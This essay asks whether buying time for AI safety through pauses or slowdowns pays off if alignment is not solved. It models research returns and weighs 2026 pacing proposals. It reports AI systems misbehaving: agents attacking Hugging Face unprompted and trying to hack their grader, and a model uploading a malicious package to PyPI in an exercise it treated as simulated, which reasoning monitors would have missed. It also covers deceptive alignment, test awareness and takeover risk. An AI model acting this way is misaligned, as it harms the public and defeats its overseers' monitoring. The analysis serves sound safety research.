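# Does buying time for AI safety pay off if no solution arrives?

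## What does it mean to buy time for AI safety?

People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a delay helps if alignment, the main technical problem, is still unsolved when the delay ends. Some think every month of delay makes catastrophe less likely, while others think such a delay only postpones the outcome.

Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its designers and users intend. The problem is most serious for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, because people could no longer check its work. If such a system had goals its makers did not intend, people might be unable to correct it afterwards. Company delays, laws and treaties could postpone superintelligence and give people longer to prepare. The two sides disagree about whether that preparation has any value if it falls short of a solution.

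### The debate in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer and blogger Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for this. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

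In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI research itself, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that present models are worth studying, and that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. He did not claim that a year or two would be enough to solve alignment.

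Governments were unenthusiastic. President Trump refused and Xi Jinping spoke of a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meanwhile, researchers felt a growing sense of urgency. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) estimates that superintelligence will arrive perhaps in early 2028 if nobody slows down. It concludes that in many futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, avoiding catastrophe requires aggressive pacing or a pause within six to twelve months.

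On 30 November, Amodei (2026) suggested specific waiting periods in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, and he doubted that anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

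### The terms, with a case for each

*Time bought* is the extra time before someone builds or releases a dangerous level of AI, compared with what would have happened otherwise. It can be much shorter than the delay that produced it. For its next model, Anthropic postponed pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay is at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that such a delay, if research continues meanwhile, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. At that rate, each day bought takes 14 to 21 days of delay. The gain is probably small because researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the January run benefits from those improvements.

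Anthropic also pledged that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates a total delay of 84 days, assuming six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that the same rule applied throughout the acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The estimates use different endpoints, but part of the gap comes from Häggström's assumption, which he calls optimistic, that no progress happens during the waits. Researchers could keep working with the previous model. Every estimate of time bought depends on a model of AI progress, because nobody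 can observe what would have happened without the delay.

*Lead time* is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it can delay without being overtaken. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap at a few months between the leading US companies and generally six to twelve months between US and Chinese models. A six-week standstill would use up about half of a three-month lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which many in the industry think a slowdown may soon be necessary but no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

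A *pause* stops a defined kind of AI development for a period. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A *slowdown* lets development continue at a lower rate, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does. Amodei's "pacing" is a slowdown, since he says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. The commentator Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to strap a rocket engine to it.

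An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Each generation of models helps build the next, and better models speed up the research. A mild early form is already visible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the company's engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Code shipped is a loose measure of research progress, and Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement. He thinks it may soon be able to, and that any company letting it do so would be ill-advised.

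*Takeover risk* is the probability that misaligned AI systems permanently seize control from humans. The Hugging Face attack showed misaligned behaviour on a far smaller scale. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance, but the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. That would be an enormous loss, but unlike a takeover, people could recover from it. In *AI #194*, thezvi quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in November 2026 saw a "material risk of AI takeover" in the next six to twelve months. The same post warns that many people had revised their forecasts too far.

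*Handoff* is the point at which humans entrust AI systems with safety research, or with other decisions, that they can no longer check in full. Noahpinion describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% performance improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. This was not a handoff, because people could still score both results on one scale. But if an AI system proposed a way to align its own successor, and people could test the proposal only by building the successor, they would have to take it on trust, and accepting it would be a handoff.

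### From two weeks to an open-ended halt

The delays under discussion differ by a factor of several hundred. Anthropic has committed to delays of 14 days per model and six weeks for one training run. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

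The length of the lead also limits how long a delay can last. A single company can delay for a few months at most before a rival passes it. The United States as a whole has a lead of perhaps six to twelve months over China, so the extra year or two in Amodei's September essay is already at or beyond that limit. He would extend the lead with export controls and, as his last step, seek coordination with China. Some people think there is more room than these figures suggest. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critique of the November essay, thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself after catching up.

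The "many years" that Lifland asks for almost certainly need an international deal, as he says. So do proposals for delays of about a decade, and his preferred deal appears in a set of scenarios titled *AI 2040*. The longest delay has no fixed end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, introduced a statement that more than 50,000 people had signed by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. A test that must be met before a pause or slowdown ends is called an *exit condition*. Pachocki proposed a milder version in November 2026. According to Mint's *Explained*, developers would agree on limits to their models' capabilities and would not cross them until their ability to understand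 and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

The objection that a pause merely postpones the outcome applies to pauses that end on a set date or collapse, but not to a pause that everyone keeps to until its exit condition is met.

### Three things that people call a solution

A solution usually means a way to reliably align AI far more capable than humans. Lifland has this in mind when he says the work will take longer than a year or two. If no solution arrives, the delay ends and the next developer to build superintelligence gambles on partial techniques. The delay has then helped only if those techniques, or the people applying them, are better than they would have been without it. Some danger could remain even with a solution. Anews reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, warned that a system designed to act in line with human intentions could still be difficult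 to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

A lower bar is *AI trustworthy enough to take over safety research*. People would need to align a system roughly as capable as a good human researcher, make sure it is not deceiving them, and let it work on how to align superintelligence. A pause could therefore succeed without people solving that problem themselves. It would fail if capable automated researchers existed but nobody could tell whether to trust them. Developers would then have to hand over the research anyway or keep relying on human researchers while competitors accelerate.

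Pachocki gives reasons to expect trouble on this route. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make trust harder to establish. He also thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pre-training. A trustworthy automated researcher might therefore still finish too late. These are only expectations, and the Noahpinion example suggests otherwise for at least one well-defined problem.

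*A political settlement that removes the race* would not answer the technical question, but it would remove the reason to build superintelligence before someone has answered it. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global coordination mechanism loosely modeled on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. The magazine also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic meant it. With a settlement, a delay may have no fixed end date, whereas without one it lasts roughly until a rival catches up with the leader, whatever state the research is in.

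Suppose the US companies hold back for a year and nobody finds a way to make superintelligence safe. The year would still have changed what happens next if it produced monitoring good enough to certify an automated safety researcher, or verification technology that let Washington and Beijing sign a deal. The claim that delay only postpones the outcome is strongest if the year produces none of these three things. Even if the claim is true, delay can still be worth something. Häggström expects Anthropic's plan to end in catastrophe, but says he would normally be happy with three months of extra life. He objects to the plan because he thinks Amodei has better options, including not building superintelligence at all.

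### The risk curve, and what time is supposed to produce

The dispute can be drawn as a *risk curve*, which plots the probability of catastrophe against the amount of time bought. People who think every month helps expect the curve to slope down from the start. Those who think a pause that ends without a solution only postpones the outcome expect it to stay nearly flat until alignment is solved and then drop. The shape of the curve determines whether a short delay is worthwhile.

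Amodei and Lifland both expect more time to lower the risk. Their statements can both be true, because a year or two might greatly reduce a high risk and still leave it well above the "very small" level for which Lifland thinks many years are necessary. They disagree about how far domestic measures can reduce the risk. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that such measures could make it very small with little international coordination, but notes that Amodei never says so outright.

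Extra time does not lower risk by itself, but people who want to buy it expect it to produce research, institutions and public awareness. The research covers alignment methods, monitoring and the study of present models that Amodei has in mind. The institutions include laws, shared limits and independent evaluators inside the companies who can check whether anyone is keeping a promise to slow down. Public awareness matters because a government will impose a delay only if voters and politicians want one, and Amodei also counts time for public deliberation among the gains. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against campaigns for companies to stop unilaterally. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, summarizes his view that a global pause benefits from mass awareness, educated politicians and verification technology, while companies that race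 on without a pause benefit from having people inside who take alignment seriously. So the same use of extra time could be valuable on one route and largely wasted on the other.

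## Does risk fall steadily with time, or only past a threshold?

Suppose that alignment is a single problem and that solving it takes a fixed amount of research, D, measured in years at a steady pace. Risk then stays the same until researchers have done that much work, at which point it drops to zero. If D is 12, a delay that gives researchers 11 years doesn't reduce the risk at all, but one more year eliminates it.

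But nobody knows where the threshold is, so anyone planning a delay has to average over all the places it could be. The chance that researchers have a solution by year t is the probability that D, the number of years a solution takes, is t or less. Someone who thinks D is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20 should expect each year of delay to add five percentage points to the chance of a solution. The first year will turn out to have been useless in 19 of the 20 cases, but it is still as good a bet as any other year.

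So a person can consistently believe that only a complete solution counts and that every month helps, depending on how they spread their probability over D. How much a higher chance of a solution reduces risk also depends on how likely failure is to be fatal. Raising the chance of a solution by five percentage points lowers the chance of catastrophe by five points if failure is always fatal, and by two and a half if failure is fatal half the time.

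### Not knowing how hard the problem is

In a series of posts in 2014 and 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a simple treatment of how to prioritise research when people cannot guess a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that a person would put no more than 30% probability on any tenfold range of difficulty, such as 1 to 10 years or 5 to 50.

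Someone who knows this little about the problem's difficulty, D, has little reason to favour one scale over a neighbouring one, so Cotton-Barratt approximates their belief as flat on a logarithmic scale. D is then as likely to lie between 1 and 2 years of work as between 2 and 4, or between 20 and 40. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success after z years of work is log(z/x) / log(y/x).

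If a solution takes between 1 and 100 years and each doubling of the time adds the same chance of finding it, ln 2 / ln 100 or about 15 points, then the chance of a solution is 15% by year 2, 30% by year 4 and 50% by year 10. The gain from one more month is inversely proportional to the time already spent, so it falls from about 1.8 points at year 1 to 0.18 at year 10. Economists call a curve with such diminishing returns concave.

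Those figures are for a plan made at the start. Researchers who reach year 10 without a solution have learned that D is more than 10, which rules out half of the original probability. Their next month has a 0.36% chance of success, twice the figure in the plan. Cotton-Barratt's formula for the chance per unit of work at that point is 1 / (z × (ln y − ln z)), where z is the work done so far and y is the most that could be needed. By year 90 the monthly chance has climbed back to almost 0.9%, but only because the model assumes that nobody will need more than 100 years, which is implausible for alignment. He also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. Under it, the chance per unit of work is α/z, where α sets how thick the tail is, and it keeps falling. Both formulas contain the factor 1/z, and both assume that the problem has a solution. For someone who gives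 a 30% chance to alignment being impossible, every planned gain shrinks by 30%, so the 1.8 points at year 1 become 1.3.

The range of 1 to 100 years is also too narrow for real ignorance, because it puts half of the probability in each tenfold range, above Cotton-Barratt's limit of 30%. To meet that limit, the range has to span a factor of about 2,150, for example from 1 year to 2,150 years. Doubling the time then adds 9 percentage points instead of 15, and an extra month at year 1 adds 1.1. Greater ignorance makes each doubling add less, because the same 100 points are spread over more doublings.

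The approximation fails when people do know something about the limits. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that takes a known amount of work, so nobody can finish without doing that work. In early 2020, for example, doubling a budget of $1 million could not have vaccinated billions of people, whatever the laboratories found. Alignment could have a similar repetitive part. If certifying any method takes three years of tests on successive generations of models, a two-year delay cannot produce a certified solution, and the early part of the risk curve is flat.

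### When research effort grows

All of this assumes that research proceeds at a steady pace, but safety research has not. If the total work done doubles at regular intervals, the exponential growth cancels the logarithm. Suppose again that D lies between 1 and 100 units of work, and that the total doubles every year. Each year then adds 15 points, or about 1.25 a month. The gain is the same in year 5 as in year 1, until the total reaches 100 units after 6.6 years. If the total doubles every six months, each month adds 2.5 points.

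Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, turned this into a general prediction that exponentially growing inputs produce steady progress. He credits the philosopher Nicholas Rescher with inferring logarithmic returns in 1978 from the observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that US drug approvals have also followed roughly a straight line as spending grew exponentially, though he says it is unclear whether the exhaustion of easy discoveries explains all of it. Returns may be higher than logarithmic when a field is new and lower when it is nearly finished. Alignment is a young field, which is a modest reason to expect more from early work than logarithmic returns would imply.

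*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies the same reasoning to AI safety. If work on the problem grows exponentially and an intervention permanently raises the total by 1%, the expected benefit is the same whether the world needs a solution in ten years or in fifty. Cotton-Barratt calls the assumption of unbroken growth probably unrealistic, and a pause could easily break it. A pause that freezes the AI systems safety researchers rely on might leave effort constant, and then returns diminish again. If better AI speeds up the growth, total work rises faster than exponentially and each month is worth more than the one before. The same belief about difficulty can therefore give diminishing, constant or increasing returns, depending on what happens to effort during the delay.

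An earlier paper, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), relied on judgement to estimate that risk falls steadily with time. It put the probability that a superintelligence built at that time would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%, and guessed that each year of alignment research would remove one point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Progress could slow as easy results run out, or speed up as more researchers join and their work becomes more relevant because they can experiment on systems closer to superintelligence. The paper guessed that these effects roughly cancel out. One point a year is about 0.08 points a month, compared with 1.25 in the growth example above. Both estimates are linear, but a three-month delay reduces risk about fifteen times as much in the growth example.

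### Breakthroughs and gradual progress

The chance that somebody has the decisive idea might be the same small probability every month, however long the field has been trying, rather than depending on research accumulating towards a fixed total. Discovery would then be a Poisson process, like radioactive decay. If the rate is 10% a year, the chance that the problem is still unsolved is 90.5% after one year, 50% after seven and 25% after fourteen.

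If there are no breakthroughs and steady work instead removes 9.5% of the remaining risk every year, half of the risk is left after seven years and a quarter after fourteen. Expected risk then follows the same curve as it does when safety depends on a breakthrough. Someone who expects a breakthrough in alignment and someone who expects gradual engineering progress can therefore agree in advance on exactly how much a delay of a given length is worth. They will disagree afterwards about what it achieved, because a seven-year pause without a breakthrough has achieved nothing if safety depends on one, but has halved the risk if progress is gradual. They should also disagree about how to end the pause, because a recognisable breakthrough is a reason to stop waiting that day.

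The rate at which risk falls is itself unknown. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who tries approaches to a problem without knowing which are valid or whether the problem is easy or hard. Valid approaches produce breakthroughs at random, at a constant average rate that is higher if the problem is easy. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a breakthrough rate of 50% a year, or hard, with a rate of 2%. The chance of a breakthrough in the first month is about 2.2%. After five years without success, the probability that the problem is hard has risen to 92%, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next month is about 0.5%. The chance falls because the researchers have learned that the problem is probably hard, though the problem itself hasn't changed.

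In Wu's model, failure could mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, so the best strategy alternates between inventing new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Someone who knew how hard the problem was would never return to an abandoned approach. If a pause ended after two years without a solution, people would be left arguing over which explanation was right. If a person's uncertainty about the success rate follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, then the expected success rate after t years of failure is α / (β + t), where β reflects how confident they were at the start. This is Cotton-Barratt's Pareto formula with time shifted by β.

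Gradual progress also has a complication when risk is high. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard, meaning the monthly chance of catastrophe, of every later model. In his scenario, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months if a company puts all its computing power into safety research. He fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements and stresses that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. The scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe over a period of full-speed development. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

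If researchers repeatedly halve the hazard of everything that follows, and we ignore any danger during the learning itself, a 75% risk falls to 50%, then to 29%, 16% and 8%. Each halving removes less risk than the one before. For someone who starts at 99%, the same halvings take the risk to 90%, 68%, 44% and 25%, so the first removes only 9 points while the third removes about 25. Under this arithmetic, returns increase as long as H is above 1, which corresponds to a risk above 63%. A very pessimistic person can therefore believe in steady technical progress and still expect the first few months of it to reduce the risk only slightly.

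A regulator can also create a threshold even if risk itself falls steadily. Gan studies a ceiling on monthly hazard like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed. In his scenario, the developer of the most capable model must halve the model's hazard about 5.8 times to comply, which takes at least 17 months. A company that has halved it five times has removed 97% of the hazard but still exceeds the ceiling.

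### MacAskill and Dai on the shape of the curve

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI risk, debated this question online with regard to dangers other than AI takeover, namely the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power, and AI used to manipulate people. Dai thought that without a pause of several decades, at least one of these would probably stay unsolved. MacAskill objected to defining the goal as solving these problems or reaching an acceptable level of risk, and preferred to ask how much expected good a given slowdown does.

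He answered that the value of a slowdown is at least as concave as the logarithm of the length of the intelligence explosion. If it is exactly logarithmic, stretching the explosion from 6 months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from 10 years to 20, and is far easier to achieve. He thought returns probably diminish faster than that, because research usually works this way and because a problem can at most be completely solved. He expected particular gains from short pauses because people would not be taken by surprise, and because society might reach an intermediate state from which it could find its own way to a good future.

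The upper limit guarantees that the curve eventually flattens, but it doesn't determine the curve's early shape. An S-shaped curve also has an upper limit, and its returns increase at first.

MacAskill's comparison also depends on when he starts counting. He counts from the beginning of the intelligence explosion, which makes sense if AI systems do so much research during it that all earlier work hardly counts. Suppose researchers have already done the equivalent of ten years of work at the pace they will keep during the slowdown. Extending the time from 6 months to 12 then raises total work from 10.5 years to 11, and extending it from 10 years to 20 raises total work from 20 years to 30. On a logarithmic scale, the extra decade is worth almost nine times as much as the extra half year. The half year is still worth more per month, but only a little over twice as much, compared with twenty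 times as much when counting from the start of the explosion.

Dai replied that his original point did not depend on the shape of the curve. But he saw three large sources of increasing returns, or convexity: several problems that must all be solved, human intelligence enhancement during a long pause, and a point at which humanity starts making good decisions about AI.

### Several problems that all need solving

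If a near-optimal future requires people to solve N separate problems, the chance of success is the product of the chances of solving each one. Dai illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is in years, the chance of solving a single problem starts at 50%, and the chance of failure halves every decade. The chance of solving four such problems is f^4, which is 6% at the start, 32% after 10 years, 59% after 20 and 77% after 30. It rises by 25 percentage points in the first decade and 27 in the second, whereas the chance of solving a single problem rises by 25 and then 12.5.

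When there are several problems to solve, the returns to extra time can rise before they fall, because progress on one problem helps only if the others also work out, and early on they probably won't. Suppose there are N problems, each with a chance q of failure that shrinks by a constant proportion each year, as in Dai's formula. The value of a little more time is then proportional to N × q × (1 − q)^(N−1), which grows until q falls to 1/N and shrinks after that. With one problem, returns diminish from the beginning. With four, they increase until each problem's chance of failure is down to 25%, and with twenty, until it is 5%. Gan's limit of H = 1 is the same rule in another form, because N problems that each fail with a small probability q have a total hazard of about N × q.

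In Dai's example, each extra year of pause adds more than the last for the first ten years, though the increase is fairly gentle. The first year adds about 1.8 percentage points to the chance of solving all four problems, and the best year, around year 10, adds 2.9. Even a short pause therefore helps appreciably. But the example gives each problem a 50% chance of being solved with no extra time. If the time needed to solve each problem is instead spread evenly on a log scale between 1 and 100 years, the chance of solving all four is 0.05% after two years, 6% after ten and 18% after twenty, and returns increase until about year 20. So the number of problems matters most to people who already think that each one is hard.

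The multiplication is valid only if the problems are independent, and they probably are not. The same researchers or AI systems would work on all of them, and a trustworthy automated researcher might solve all four in quick succession. In Wu's model, all approaches share one unknown difficulty, so bad news about one lowers the odds that the others will work. If there is an even chance that the four problems are independent and an even chance that either all get solved or none do, the increasing stretch disappears.

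It matters just as much whether a single failure destroys everything. Dai was talking about a near-optimal future and the loss of most of the universe's potential value, which is a much higher bar than avoiding a takeover. If each unsolved problem destroyed half of the remaining value instead of all of it, the expected share of value would follow Dai's curve ten years ahead, just past the increasing stretch.

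| Years of pause | One problem | Four independent problems, all needed | Even chance that the four stand or fall together | Four independent problems, each failure costs half the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 53% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% | 73% | 77% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% | 85% | 88% |

Cotton-Barratt's theoretical argument for logarithmic returns covers the opposite extreme, in which the benefits of solved problems add up. He imagines a field of problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, each with its own benefit. If researchers start with the easy ones, each doubling of their effort brings roughly the same total benefit, after the fact as well as in expectation. This holds less well if they cannot tell which problems are easy. In one of his examples, 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, receive equal resources in parallel.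 Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of extra work falls by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the 2 expected under logarithmic returns. He suspects that the gap is an artefact of the model.

His field and Dai's could contain the same list of problems. If a good monitoring method is useful even while other problems remain unsolved, the benefits add up and early months count for a lot. If a partly aligned superintelligence is as deadly as an unaligned one, the chances of solving each problem multiply instead.

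Dai considers several problems that people must all solve, but there may also be several routes to safety, any one of which would be enough. Possible routes include a method for aligning superintelligence, an automated researcher that people can trust, and a political settlement that ends the race. If there are two independent routes, each following the four-problem curve from Dai's example, the chance that at least one succeeds is 12% at the start, 53% after 10 years and 83% after 20. The first decade then adds 41 points and the second adds 30. Having to solve every problem delays the gains within each route, and having more than one route brings them forward again.

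### Enhanced humans and better decisions

Dai argues that each maturing cohort of people with enhanced intelligence could greatly speed up work on all of the problems. In the earlier model, this is a late jump in the pace of research. Suppose that D is spread between 1 and 100 years of work at the present pace, and that the first enhanced cohort multiplies the pace by ten at year 20. A month is then worth 0.09 points just before year 20 and 0.9 just after. Returns do increase here, but only for a pause that lasts at least two decades. This gives someone choosing between three months and a year no reason to think that either is useless. A trustworthy automated researcher would produce the same jump, possibly much sooner.

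MacAskill's remaining source is a threshold in collective judgement. If humanity gets far enough to see, for instance, that it should pause AI until the overall risk is acceptable, then the last bit of time needed to get there has enormous value. This is plausible, but we don't know where the threshold is, and averaging over the possible places smooths it out like any other. A large benefit from crossing the threshold makes every month that might get us there more valuable, but it favours long pauses over short ones only if the threshold is probably far away. MacAskill's remark about surprise amounts to a bet that much of the improvement in judgement comes early.

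### Where the probability lies

People disagree about the shape mostly because they differ on how hard the problem is likely to be and on how much past work to count. The table below shows the chance of a solution after various delays for four states of belief, counting in years of research from now. The first has a median of 3 years and about a one in six chance that a solution takes more than 6. The second has the same spread around a median of 30 years. The third has a median of 10 years and no more than 30% of the probability in any tenfold range, so it passes Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance. The fourth starts with the same ignorance but adds that researchers have already done ten years of comparable work and failed.

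| Belief about difficulty | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few years | 6% | 28% | 77% | 96% | almost 100% |
| Decades | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 50% |
| No idea | 22% | 30% | 41% | 50% | 64% |
| No idea, after ten years of failure | 3% | 5% | 11% | 18% | 36% |

Only the third row looks like MacAskill's curve from the start, and its first entry is hard to believe. Few people who follow the field would give a 22% chance to somebody solving alignment in the next twelve months. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that people know enough about fusion to be sure that another $100 today will not solve it today. The fourth row counts past failures, which lowers the first-year chance to 3%. The curve is then almost a straight line for several years, at roughly 0.2 points a month.

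In the first row, the second and third years are each worth about four times as much as the first, so there is a kind of threshold, but a delay of two or three years can reach it. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk fits this row much better than the others, unless he expects partial progress to help a lot. Lifland, who expects the work to take longer than that, sounds closer to the second or fourth row. None of the rows includes the downsides of waiting, which Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs against safety progress.

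For someone in the second row, a delay of a few months does almost nothing to help reach a solution, and even five years gives only half a point. This holds whether they think that only a solution matters or that progress is gradual but its first few decades make little difference.

Few people are certain which row is right. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to "decades" and 10% to "a few years". Six months of delay then raises the chance of a solution by about 0.05 percentage points, one year by 0.6 and two years by 2.8. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 10% chance that the problem is easier than they expect.

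## What does safety research yield if alignment is not solved?

The chances in the last table are for complete solutions only. Research that falls short of one can still make a takeover less likely in four ways.

Researchers can make a particular system less likely to be misaligned, for instance by finding training data that makes a model lie less, even if they don't know whether the same data would work on its successors. They can make misalignment easier to notice before release, with better tests or tools that read a model's reasoning. They can make AI systems more useful and trustworthy as research assistants, which speeds up the rest of the work. And they can produce evidence that changes decisions, such as a demonstration that convinces a company to hold a model back.

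Suppose a developer is about to release the first AI system that might be able to seize control. There is an 80% chance that the system is misaligned, an 80% chance that nobody would notice if it were, and a 62.5% chance that an undetected misaligned system could take over. The takeover risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625, or 40%. The developer waits a year instead, and by then researchers have lowered the chance of misalignment to 70% and the chance of missing it to 60%. The risk is now 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.625, or about 26%. The system is probably still misaligned, and the misalignment would probably still go unnoticed, but the risk has fallen by about a third.

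Better training alone would have removed 5 percentage points, and better tests alone would have removed 10. A takeover in this example requires three things to go wrong, so making any one of them less likely helps immediately. By contrast, early progress on one problem helps little when people must solve several at once, as the last section showed.

The risk is 26% if a developer who notices misalignment always acts on it. If one developer in three would release the system anyway, the risk is 32%. Evidence strong enough to stop all of them would therefore lower the risk by about 6 percentage points, even if it does nothing to improve the system. Research assistants aren't a factor in the multiplication, but they affect how far the factors fall in a year.

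### When safeguards fail together

The calculation also assumes that the improvements are independent. For example, suppose there are 100 possible versions of the release. The system is misaligned in 80 of them, the tests miss the misalignment in 64 of those, and the system can take over in 40.

If researchers train against the misbehaviour that their tests reveal, which is the easiest thing to do, the 10 versions they repair would all come from the 16 that the tests already caught, and the repairs would prevent no takeovers. If better tests also expose 16 of the 64 hidden cases, 48 remain hidden and 30 end in a takeover, so the risk is 30% instead of 26%. If the most capable systems are also the best at hiding, the 16 newly exposed cases might all be systems that couldn't have taken over anyway, and the risk would stay at 40%.

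Any plan that stacks imperfect safeguards is weaker if the safeguards tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. The three methods that are cheapest to add to current training share almost all of their weaknesses. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the answers that human raters prefer. The second replaces the human raters with an AI system, and the third uses a weaker model to supervise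 a stronger one. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and edits a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, mostly fail under different conditions from each other. All but one of the seven methods could fail if the model generalises badly from its alignment training.

Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. If they are right, a year spent refining the methods that companies can adopt with little sacrifice improves safety less than a year spent on a method that fails for different reasons. Some of these alternative methods currently make models less capable, so a company in a race has a reason to avoid them. A delay that binds every company would weaken that reason.

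*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, including that capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace and that tests can reveal dangerous abilities. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, there is only a 43% chance that all eight hold. The essay recommends adding actions that work when the others fail. Google's plan does some of this by including measures to limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

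In 2026, during a security exercise before release, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The exercise was meant to be a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and 15 outside systems installed the package. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later tested monitors that read such reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and they would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to the same false conclusion. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

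### The first attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that gains of this kind would matter against a superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can test and correct as many weaker AI systems as they like, but the first system able to kill everyone and stop people from changing its goals must already be aligned, because failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, as Adler points out in a review of the book.

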